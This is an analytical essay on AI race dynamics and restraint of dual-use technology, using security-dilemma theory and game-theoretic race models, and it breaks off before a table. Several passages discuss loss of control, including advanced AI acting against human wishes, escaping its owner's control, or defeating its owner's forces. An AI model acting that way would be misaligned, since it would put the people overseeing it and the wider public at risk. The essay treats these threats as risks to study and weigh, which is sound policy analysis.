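# Geopolitical Competition and the Choice Between Restraint and Deployment of Dual-Use Technologies

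## The question and the ideas it needs

A dual-use technology serves both civilian and military purposes, often with the same equipment and knowledge. Examples include nuclear reactors, rockets, gene-editing tools and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Competing governments have to decide whether to hold such a technology back because of the harm it might do, or to build and use it before a rival does. Political scientists, game theorists and people who work on AI policy disagree about how much rivalry limits governments' ability to hold back, and about whether an unstable world makes them more likely to go ahead.

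The American government faced a choice of this kind on 21 May 2026, when President Donald Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI hours before the ceremony (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). The order followed a push for some government vetting of the most powerful systems. In April the treasury secretary and the head of the central bank had called in Wall Street's chief executives to warn them about Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, amid growing concern about how well AI could find security flaws in software. A tool that finds such flaws can help a bank fix its systems or a thief break into them. Explaining the cancellation, Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". In September he gave the same reason for rejecting a slowdown that the heads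 of several leading AI companies had requested, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

### Restraint, development and deployment

Restraint here means a decision not to develop a technology, to develop it more slowly, or not to deploy or use it in some way. Deployment means putting a developed technology to real use, as distinct from researching or building it. The distinction matters because technologies are sometimes developed without being deployed. In the Second World War, the main powers in Europe built up large stocks of poison gas but did not use them on the battlefield, so they showed restraint in using the gas but little in producing it. Similarly, a laboratory can learn to edit an organism's genes without anyone ever releasing the edited organism.

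Among the American episodes of 2026, vetting before release would have restricted deployment, while the September proposal concerned development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, asked companies to improve their models more slowly, without halting training, so that safety work could keep up. One reason he gave was that AI now does a growing part of the work of building the next generation of AI. This blurs the distinction between development and deployment, because a company can keep a new model from the public and still use it to build the next one. Such a company appears to its customers to be holding back, but it gives up very little of its competitive position.

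These decisions are grave because some dual-use technologies may also be transformative, meaning they could change the economy or the balance of power on a large scale. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI as capable as people at most mental work could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution. Some of the writers they discuss think the first state to build AI well beyond that level could dominate the world. A government that believes this will judge a six-month delay quite differently from one that expects only a useful new industry.

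### Three meanings of instability

People who say that an unstable world favours deployment can mean any of three things: that agreements between states are weak or about to lapse, that power is evenly spread among several states or shifting from one to another, or that there is an acute threat of war. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses the word for conflict between states, which is closest to the third meaning.

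The three conditions do not always rise and fall together. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, a major arms agreement ended with little danger of war between Washington and Moscow. Before 1914, by contrast, commitments were firm and the threat of war was severe. The political scientist Robert Jervis describes European powers that fixed their alliances in advance because they expected short wars. An even spread of power need not be dangerous. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) writes that aggression becomes next to impossible when states are of roughly equal size and defence is much easier than attack. Shifts of power are considered more dangerous, and Rendall and colleagues note that analysts since Thucydides have counted uneven growth among the causes of war.

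The three would also affect technology in different ways. A weak agreement makes each side less confident that the other will hold back. A shift in power gives the declining state a reason to act while it still can. A threat of war shortens the time that planners care about, which could even slow a new technology down, since a general who expects fighting within months may want more of the weapons that already work. So even if a statistical study found that states under military threat adopt new weapons sooner, we would learn little from it about what happens when a treaty lapses in peacetime.

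### The security dilemma

No authority stands above states to make and enforce law between them. Jervis asks why, under these conditions, states that want only to keep what they have still arm against each other. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but states seldom have measures that harmless. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and the same navy could raid any coast, stop any trade and cut off any colony. A security dilemma can arise even when no state is innocent. Jervis grants that Britain was right to see the German fleet as a weapon against it, but he argues that the British failed to see how their own fleet looked to Germany.

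Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two things. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which involves two separate questions. One is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar the other side spends on attack. If it takes less, each reaction is smaller than the step that provoked it, and an arms build-up levels off. The other is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait. If striking first is better, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side wanted.

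The other is whether observers can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones. Jervis's example is nuclear missiles as they stood in the 1970s. Missiles on land could destroy the other side's missiles as well as its cities, so every new one might be meant for a first strike. Missiles on submarines were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets and were no use for hunting other submarines. Each side could build as many as it liked without endangering the other's ability to retaliate. Putting the two conditions together gives four situations:

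| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm as aggressors do, and first strikes tempt everyone | The dilemma remains, but states can often be secure at the same time |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; states get some warning | Doubly stable |

A government's false beliefs about a technology can affect its decisions as much as true ones. In 1914, Europe's leaders acted on the belief that attack had the advantage, although trenches and machine guns had given the advantage to defence. Similarly, Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a disarming strike made possible by AI may be a fantasy, but that a government that fears one could still attack to prevent it.

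AI's place in the table is uncertain because experts disagree about whether it favours attack or defence. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect AI to help attackers, for instance by designing biological weapons or finding hidden submarines. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear power. The second condition, whether offence can be told apart from defence, looks worse. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe find that the military and civilian applications of AI are often functionally identical. An observer must therefore work out whether a rival's data centre has a military purpose before asking whether that purpose is offensive. Jervis remarks that a new transport line worries the neighbours most when it has no commercial value, because only a military motive can then explain it. Nearly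 every large AI facility has commercial value, so observers can rarely use this test.

Proposals for restraint can themselves arouse suspicion. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reported that Chinese state media saw the same September proposal as an American strategy of containment. This view had some basis, since Amodei had coupled the slowdown with tighter controls on advanced chip exports to China.

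### Two games

Railways were a dual-use technology too. In a footnote, Jervis quotes a 1903 memorandum in which a British army officer considered building them near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money without improving its position. The officer concluded that Britain should build. He did not mention the possibility that neither side would, and Jervis observes that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

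Two simple games differ only in how the sides rank that missing outcome. In the tables, 4 is a side's best result and 1 its worst, and A's result is listed first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Trust does not help, because a side that is certain the other will hold back still gains more by racing. For restraint to become rational, either the payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty for cheating, or the game has to be repeated. Jervis points out that when the same players expect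 to keep meeting indefinitely, racing is no longer the only rational choice.

| Coordination game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained and racing if the other races. Jervis uses the older name, the stag hunt, from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a rabbit. The obstacle is now doubt. Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will hold back. Write *R* for the value to A of mutual restraint, *T* for racing alone, *P* for mutual racing and *S* for holding back alone. Holding back is the better bet for A when

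Two rival states can each restrain or deploy a dual-use technology. A state's payoff is *R* if both restrain, *S* if it alone restrains, *T* if it alone deploys, and *P* if both deploy. If it believes the other will restrain with probability *p*, restraint has the higher expected payoff when *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* > *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*. When *R* > *T* and *P* > *S*, this is equivalent to *p* > (*P* − *S*) / [(*P* − *S*) + (*R* − *T*)].

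If we treat the ranks in the table as amounts, A must be more than 50 per cent sure that B will show restraint for restraint to be its own better choice. If being left behind would be a catastrophe, worth −7 instead of 1, that threshold rises to 90 per cent. A government can therefore prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome and still race because it is only 80 per cent sure that its rival will show restraint.

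This is why Jervis treats the fear of being exploited, the size of *S*, as the strongest force behind the security dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. In the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to let the Soviet Union take a lead, while supporters answered that if the Russians got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Doubt about *p* is also hard to remove, even between governments on good terms, since no leader can bind a successor.

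The game two rivals are playing depends on the technology as well as their intentions. If a lone winner gains a great deal, *T* exceeds *R* and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If racing is likely to cause an accident that ruins the winner too, *T* falls, and the same two states may be in a coordination game. Formal models of technology races assign numbers to these quantities.

### Who makes the choice

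The tables treat each state as a single player, but no state acts as one. Governments have to weigh security, growth and votes together. Binkley and O'Brien describe an administration that counted on AI to expand the economy, and a Republican party split between the AI industry and voters worried about jobs and electricity bills. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, found Congress divided and inactive.

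Armed forces have the narrower task of preparing for the worst that a rival might do. They take the blame if it comes as a surprise, so few general staff officers support a plan in which both sides build nothing. Jervis adds that pressure from a military-industrial complex can make weapons attractive for their own sake. But soldiers have to rely on the equipment they are given, so they have reason to distrust a system that nobody has tested properly.

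Companies compete with domestic as well as foreign firms, and would do so even if China had no AI industry. The company that comes first takes much of the profit, while most of the damage from a serious accident would fall on other people. Amodei warns that commercial incentives can feed a race to the bottom on safety. He also says that some of the coordination needed to slow the race is legally difficult for companies and would need government support. Outsiders have reason to be wary both when companies warn about China and when they ask for a slowdown. Rendall and colleagues observe that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from the technology industry. Hürriyet Daily News reported that when the industry's leaders asked for a slowdown, Trump's ally David Sacks told them to stop presenting it as "purely altruistic".

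### Four views and what divides them

Some argue that rivalry leaves no room for restraint, because a state that holds back gives a possibly decisive lead to one that does not. Others argue that restraint is in each rival's own interest, because racing raises the risk of a disaster for all of them, especially a loss of control, in which advanced AI acts against human wishes and people can no longer correct it. Some strategists think that threats and reassurance can hold rivals back if each state expects to suffer for racing and to be left in peace if it refrains. Some critics argue that talk of a race helps create one by convincing each side that the other is already racing.

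Much of the disagreement comes down to questions of fact:

- Do insecure states adopt new technologies sooner, and in which of the three senses of instability?
- Have states held back from profitable or militarily useful genetic engineering, and why?
- When competition sharpens, do companies, governments and armies cut back on testing and safety?
- How large is the first-mover advantage, the gain from having a technology before a rival rather than second, and how long does it last?
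- How likely is an accident that would ruin the winner as well as the loser, and how much likelier does racing make it?
- Can rivals check that the others are keeping an agreement without exposing their own secrets?
- Is the rival in fact racing, or only thought to be?

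## The view that rivalry leaves no room for restraint

People who hold this view argue that where states compete with no authority above them, those that refuse a powerful technology lose ground to those that adopt it, so refusal does not last. They conclude that since somebody will build advanced AI, a country that means to use it carefully should build it first. One can accept the claim about history and still doubt the advice, because what happens to states over a century does not determine how fast one state should develop AI this year.

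### Competition as a filter

The general claim is a form of technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own course and shapes the societies that use it. Scholars mostly use the term as a criticism, since people clearly choose what to invent and adopt. The version that matters here accepts that societies can choose or reject a technology for any reason, including religion, taste or fear of accidents. But if the technology brings wealth or military strength, the societies that adopt it gain at the expense of the others. Those others then lose territory or influence, or adopt the technology themselves. The technologies that spread are therefore the ones that confer power, whether or not anyone thinks them good. Governments that foresee this adopt early, so the pressure can affect a country that has never lost a war.

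A society's freedom to choose therefore depends on how hard its rivals press it. In the seventeenth century, after a long period of civil war, Japan's Tokugawa rulers restricted gun-making and let it decline. No foreign army threatened them, and the policy lasted about two hundred years. In 1853 American steam warships anchored near the capital. The government could not match their guns, and the next year it agreed to open two ports. Within a few decades Japan was building a modern army and navy.

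That history also shows a limit of the argument. Japan's restraint did it little harm for two centuries, and when the harm came, Japan had time to catch up. Those who apply the argument to AI have to add that a latecomer could not catch up, because the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would already dominate the rest. Much of the case for haste depends on how long such an advantage would last, which is disputed.

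The pressure may be worst on states that are already behind. Rendall and colleagues suggest that weaker states that are losing ground might be drawn to letting machines decide on nuclear launches, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Such a government could install a machine it knew was unreliable because it feared a disarming attack more than a malfunction.

### The case for winning

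In terms of the two games, supporters of a race think that *S*, the value of holding back alone, is very low, and they see little chance (*p*) that the rival will hold back too. They conclude that one side or the other will win, and that it matters a great deal which side does.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in his 2024 essay "The free world must prevail". He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and wants the United States and its allies to have it before China. He also argues that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to make its systems safe, while a country in a close race cannot. In the same year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AI as capable as people at most mental work.

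The Trump administration relied more on removing obstacles to private companies. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted in Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026), it said that American companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" for the country to keep its lead. Congressional leaders agreed. "We have to move at the speed that victory demands," Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told a technology forum, according to a March press release from the Office of the Speaker (2026). Johnson warned that the chance for American leadership would not last indefinitely and promised to regulate "only where we must". In June the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

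When the heads of leading AI companies asked for a slowdown in September 2026, these politicians had to say how much caution their position allowed. Johnson ruled out a moratorium on AI development, "because then we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Johnson also favoured independent auditors and more openness from developers, and said that companies that wanted to slow down should do so. This last point is hard to reconcile with the objection to a moratorium, because if all the leading American companies slowed down voluntarily, the country would lose as much ground to China as it would under a moratorium. Johnson's position makes sense if at least one company can be relied on to keep going, but then the others have little reason to stop.

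Bessent took a similar position. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he was open to talks with Beijing on "avoiding shared risks" while the administration flatly rejected any slowdown. Supporters of the race could also cite the Chinese foreign ministry, which objected to the American companies' proposal and warned against "fear-mongering", giving little sign that China wanted to stop.

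The position is compatible with testing, audits and talks, but not with giving up speed. The worry is that safety measures slow development, and that a government determined to stay ahead will keep judging the delay too great. A simple mathematical model shows when that happens.

### Safety as a tax on speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which measures how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Each unit of safety slows a team by one unit, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.

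The winner's level of safety, *s*, is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, with probability 1 − *s*, a disaster ruins every team alike and counts as 0. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to a losing team, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets an enmity of 0.4 to mean that a team thinks a rival's victory 40 per cent as bad as disaster.

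Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the best team is ahead of the second by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning in that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, because that is now the chance of avoiding disaster. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore overtakes only if

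*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can adopt a safety level of at most Δ/*e*. If Δ/*e* exceeds 1, the leader takes full precautions.

A lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4 illustrate how the race reaches that point. If the leader begins with full safety, the second team can win by lowering its own safety to just under 0.8. That is better than the 0.6 it would get by staying behind, so it cuts. The leader then cuts its own safety slightly to regain the lead, and the two teams keep responding to each other in this way until the leader's safety reaches 0.5. At that level, the second team would have to go below 0.3 to win, and staying behind is also worth 0.3 to it (0.6 × 0.5), so it has no reason to cut further. The leader wins with a 50% chance of disaster.

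At an enmity of 1, the second team gets nothing by staying behind, so it keeps cutting precautions until it has none left. This pushes the leader down to a safety level of 0.2 and leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.2, the second team never starts cutting, because it gets 0.8 by letting a fully safe leader win and slightly less by overtaking. The table gives the chance of disaster for these cases and for a shorter and a longer lead.

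| | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lead of 0.1** | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| **Lead of 0.2** | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| **Lead of 0.4** | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The second team never wins in this version of the model, but it still raises the danger because the leader has to guard against what it might do.

These numbers are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure a national lead on this scale. Real precautions also differ in how they affect a lead. A security measure that protects a model from theft may preserve the lead, while months of extra testing use it up. The most important assumption is that disaster is worth exactly 0 and losing to a hated rival is worth at least 0. Models in which disaster is much worse than defeat lead to different advice.

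### More rivals and more knowledge

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability, and a small gap between them (Δ) means little safety. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. With *n* teams, the average gap between the top two is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so it is half as large with five teams as with two. A high *μ* makes the race safer for any number of teams, because skill then matters more than skimping on safety.

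The effect of knowledge is less obvious. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. If enmity is 1 and *μ* is 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **No team knows any capability** | 0% | 60% |
| **Each team knows its own** | 33% | 67% |
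| **Every team knows all of them** | 42% | 67% |

In a race between two teams, a team that knows neither side's capability has an even chance of winning. Cutting precautions would raise that chance slightly but add a risk of disaster to the races it would have won anyway, so it stays careful. A team that knows only its own capability cuts precautions if it is weak, because it would probably lose otherwise, so the danger comes from races in which every team happens to be weak. When all capabilities are public, danger arises whenever the top two teams are close, however strong they are, and this happens more often than every team being weak.

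Both rules have exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little. Extra teams can help when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, since only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 3 per cent to just over 1 per cent.

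Supporters of a race can use the usual case to argue for a Manhattan-style project. Merging the leading American companies would remove several competitors and perhaps lengthen the lead of the one that remained. Armstrong and colleagues think encouraging teams to merge is the most useful way to reduce their number. But a merger inside one country leaves the foreign rival in the race. The results on what teams know about each other's progress complicate the arguments on both sides. Teams that hide their progress may race less hard, but secrecy also makes it difficult to build trust or reach an agreement, as Armstrong and colleagues concede.

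### When speed is worth the risk

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, speed only decides who wins. The world gains nothing from getting AI sooner, though many supporters of rapid development think it would gain a great deal. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes a benefit from speed. Its developers either follow every safety procedure or ignore them all and work *v* times as fast. A developer that ignores them has a probability *r* of a setback that wipes out its winnings. Developers in a simulated population play against each other in pairs and tend to copy those that do well.

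When the final prize is close and much larger than any income along the way, two careless developers can do better than two careful ones. Either pair splits the prize equally, but the careless pair reaches it *v* times sooner, and each member has a probability *r* of losing its half. The careless pair does better per unit of time when *v*(1 − *r*) is more than 1. If carelessness makes work 50 per cent faster, this holds for any risk below 33 per cent. Han and colleagues call the range where this condition holds the innovation zone, and rules that enforced caution there would leave the developers worse off.

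Above that level, both developers would do better if both were careful, but they may not be, because a careless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize. Suppose a developer thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless. Being careful gets it half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one, an average of a quarter. Being careless gets it the whole prize or half, an average of three quarters, multiplied by *v*(1 − *r*) to account for speed and risk. Caution has the higher expected payoff only if *v*(1 − *r*) is below one third, which here means a risk above 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, carelessness spreads through the population although everyone would do better if all were careful.

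Han and colleagues also included developers who begin carefully and then copy whatever their rival did last. Jervis expected such reciprocity to make restraint possible when the same players meet repeatedly. It works in the simulation's long races, where each round's income matters more than the distant prize. In these races, careful and reciprocating developers take over at a risk of 60 per cent. In the short races, reciprocity does not change the outcome, because a developer that has just lost the prize has little left to punish with. These results support the view that rivalry defeats restraint, but only if the prize is both very large and near, as those who hold the view already believe.

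The result is a weaker defence of racing than it may appear, because the calculations cover only what the racers win and lose. In the basic version, a careless developer risks its own winnings, and Han and colleagues find the same thresholds when the racers share the damage. Outsiders who would suffer from an accident have reason to set the acceptable risk well below 33 per cent.

### Two policies from one formula

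The safety level Δ/*e* rises when the lead grows or enmity falls. From a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, a leader can reach full safety by doubling the lead or halving the enmity. Those who want the careful country to win favour increasing the lead, which appeals to them because it depends mostly on what that country does itself. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, named both ways to do this when he wrote in August 2026 of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

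Armstrong and colleagues are more interested in the second course. They suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Bova and colleagues examine one method for companies in detail, a "windfall clause" in which each promises to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. Losing then matters less, because the winner keeps less. If companies with an enmity of 0.4 pledged half of their winnings to causes they valued as highly as their own profits, their effective enmity would fall to 0.2, and a lead of 0.2 would be enough for full safety. If they thought the donations 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, enmity would fall only to 0.25, and with the same lead the chance of disaster would be 20 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without the pledge. Companies gain more by signing when the race is more dangerous.

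Bova and colleagues note that the prize could also be economic power, which makes the idea relevant to states. But it would be difficult to enforce. They acknowledge that a company with a windfall this large might be able to obstruct the courts and keep the money. A state that had won a decisive advantage would not be answerable to any court.

The main objection to pursuing a longer lead is that doing so can increase enmity. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and that an American race could provoke it into one. In the earlier example, the formula gave a safety level of 0.5 for a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4. A crash programme that raised the lead to 0.3 would lift safety to 0.75 if nothing else changed. If the programme also alarmed the rival and doubled enmity to 0.8, safety would fall to 0.375, below its starting level. A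 longer lead improves safety only if it grows by a larger proportion than enmity does.

The politicians overlook another consequence of the derivation in their speeches. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the second team's enmity is the one that limits the leader's safety, because the second team decides whether to gamble. For an American government that believes it is ahead, what matters is how much China fears an American victory, not how much Americans fear a Chinese one. When Johnson promises to "pave the way for American dominance", or Trump writes "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", they may rally voters, but they also tell China that second place is worth very little.

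Supporters of the race have a fair answer to part of this. If Chinese leaders already expect the worst from an American victory, enmity is close to its maximum and a crash programme can hardly raise it. A lead also does not depend on anyone's good faith, and in the model a lead of 1 or more permits full safety at any enmity up to 1. Supporters can also argue that a country can extend its lead while reassuring its rival. Bessent's diplomacy is an attempt at this. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), he described a channel in November 2026 through which the two governments would share methods of testing advanced models and report serious incidents to each other, with no commitment to slow down.

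Such a channel could prevent misunderstandings and some accidents. It would do less to reduce enmity in the model's sense, which depends on what the rival expects to suffer after a safe American victory. Reassuring the rival would require something closer to the windfall clause, such as a believable promise to share the benefits or to leave its government and territory alone.

In the model, the leader gives up as much speed for safety as it can without being overtaken, and its lead reduces the danger only because it does this. A government that treats every delay as a defeat therefore gets no safety from being ahead. Aschenbrenner proposes saving the lead until AI begins to improve itself quickly, when extra care is worth most. This requires a government to keep its lead until that stage and recognise when it has arrived. Amodei and the other executives who asked for a slowdown in September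 2026 thought it was already time to start using the lead.

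## The view that restraint serves each rival's own interest

People who hold this view argue that a state concerned only with its own security and wealth does better when both sides hold back, because a race exposes even the winner to disaster. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, pictures cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can get one, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A ruler who sees other cities doing this learns that they want a horse, but not what is inside it. Likewise, the rush by companies and governments to build advanced AI does not show that rushing is good for them.

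The image leaves out the harder part of the ruler's problem. If the horses do hold treasure, a city that leaves its own outside the walls may soon be at the mercy of a rival that brought its horse in. The case for restraint therefore depends on how the danger compares with the treasure and how likely the rival is to hold back as well.

### How the case for racing can undermine itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if supporters of a race to superintelligence are right in their beliefs, the race threatens the survival of the state that is winning it. The paper grants that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Without a decisive advantage, states could tolerate coming second and would have little reason to hurry.

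One danger is war. If superintelligence could disable a nuclear deterrent, China would have to treat an American project close to success as a threat to its existence. It could attack data centres and chip factories, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid an attack. China might not realise what was at stake, but then it would not be racing. The United States might hide the project, but its size and electricity use would probably reveal it. Or China might not attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety. Better security would help stop spies from stealing the work and erasing the American lead, but it would also make an attack more tempting.

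Rendall and colleagues describe another way war could start, even if no government plans to stop a rival's project. Nobody can measure AI capabilities as precisely as they can count aircraft and missiles, so two governments might go to war because each believed it was stronger.

The next danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but they argue that a decisive advantage would make it more likely and more harmful. A system able to defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's. The advantage could be decisive only if capabilities grew too quickly for rivals to catch up or interfere, and the developers would then have equally little time to work out how to control the system.

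Even if a state avoided war and kept control of the system, the company, agency or project leader in charge of it would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign governments, which would make a coup much easier. In the United States, a coup could end the liberal democracy that victory was supposed to protect.

These arguments weaken Aschenbrenner's case for racing, which relies on a decisive advantage. They give little reason for restraint to a government that wants better AI for economic growth or ordinary military uses, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. A sudden leap in capability also complicates their own argument, because it increases the danger of not having superintelligence as well as the danger of building it.

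Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government builds superintelligence even though doing so endangers everyone. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build, which it regards as equally bad whether or not China keeps control. A government that puts its own survival first will then build. It would hold back only if it became more than 90 per cent confident that China would too.

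They nevertheless conclude that the superpowers are in a coordination game. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. With those scores, a government needs to be only about 11 per cent confident that its rival will hold back for restraint to be the better choice. The gap between 11 and 90 per cent shows that the type of game alone does little to determine how much confidence a government needs.

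### A smaller prize and a less determined rival

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all mental work at least as well as people. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the prisoner's dilemma that they think supporters of a race have in mind, then revise its payoffs one step at a time. They stress that only the order of the payoffs matters.

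| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Racers' view** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **After counting the dangers of a race** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **After shrinking the prize** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **After adding the gains from cooperation** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Their first revision lowers the value of mutual racing. Besides loss of control and preventive war, they fear that whoever controls AGI will misuse it, that many smaller disruptions will add up to a collapse, and that people will gradually hand over so many decisions to machines that they cannot take them back. Better technical ways to make AI do what its developers intend would address only loss of control. A race also makes safety research less useful. A test that reveals a danger helps only a developer that can stop, and if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long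 to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

Supporters of racing answer that more capable systems give safety researchers better material to study and may do some of the research themselves, a point Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge. This is a good reason to doubt that slower development is always safer. The argument applies less to laws, treaties and public institutions, which cannot adapt much faster just because the systems have improved.

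The second revision reflects doubts about how much a country would gain by winning. A small lead might not be decisive, a rival might steal the model or sabotage a data centre, and AI that improved itself very quickly might escape its owner's control, leaving no country with the advantage. The last revision raises the value of mutual restraint, because rivals that cooperate could share safety research and would be less likely to fight.

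Of these steps, only adding the gains from cooperation turns the table into a coordination game, in which a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. Counting the dangers leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place, since racing alone still scores 4 against 3 for mutual restraint. Shrinking the prize makes a state indifferent between racing and holding back when it is certain that its rival will hold back. A reader who doubts that Washington and Beijing would cooperate so productively can therefore accept everything said about the dangers and still conclude that they face a prisoner's dilemma.

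A more direct argument reaches the same result. The first revision lowers the score for mutual racing but leaves the score for racing alone at 4, even though a country that races alone can also lose control of its AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also deny that the rival's choice is fixed, because an American race could provoke a Chinese one. In 2025 they did not think a true race had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers were moving between countries and many developers were publishing their models. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, a case they consider unrealistic. Governments are seldom certain whether a rival will race, and the formal models show how confident they need to be.

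### When the shared cost outweighs the lead

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal pace of development and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. One country builds AGI first and receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*, which is less than 0.5. When either country accelerates, both lose *c*, the expected harm from accidents, misuse and war.

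Suppose first that the rival keeps to the normal pace. A country that accelerates raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, an increase of 0.5 − *x*. Coming first instead of second is worth *A* − *B*, so the expected gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and the price is *c*. The country accelerates if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If the rival is already accelerating, the country bears *c* whatever it does. Accelerating too raises its chance from *x* to 0.5, which brings the same gain without adding to *c*, so in this case it always accelerates. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when the gain is greater than *c* and in a coordination game when the gain is smaller.

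This example uses *A* = 10, *x* = 0.25 and *c* = 1. If the loser does nearly as well as the winner, with *B* = 8, the gain from accelerating is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which is less than the cost, so the countries are in a coordination game. If the loser does badly, with *B* = 2, the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2, which is more than the cost, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives one country's expected payoffs.

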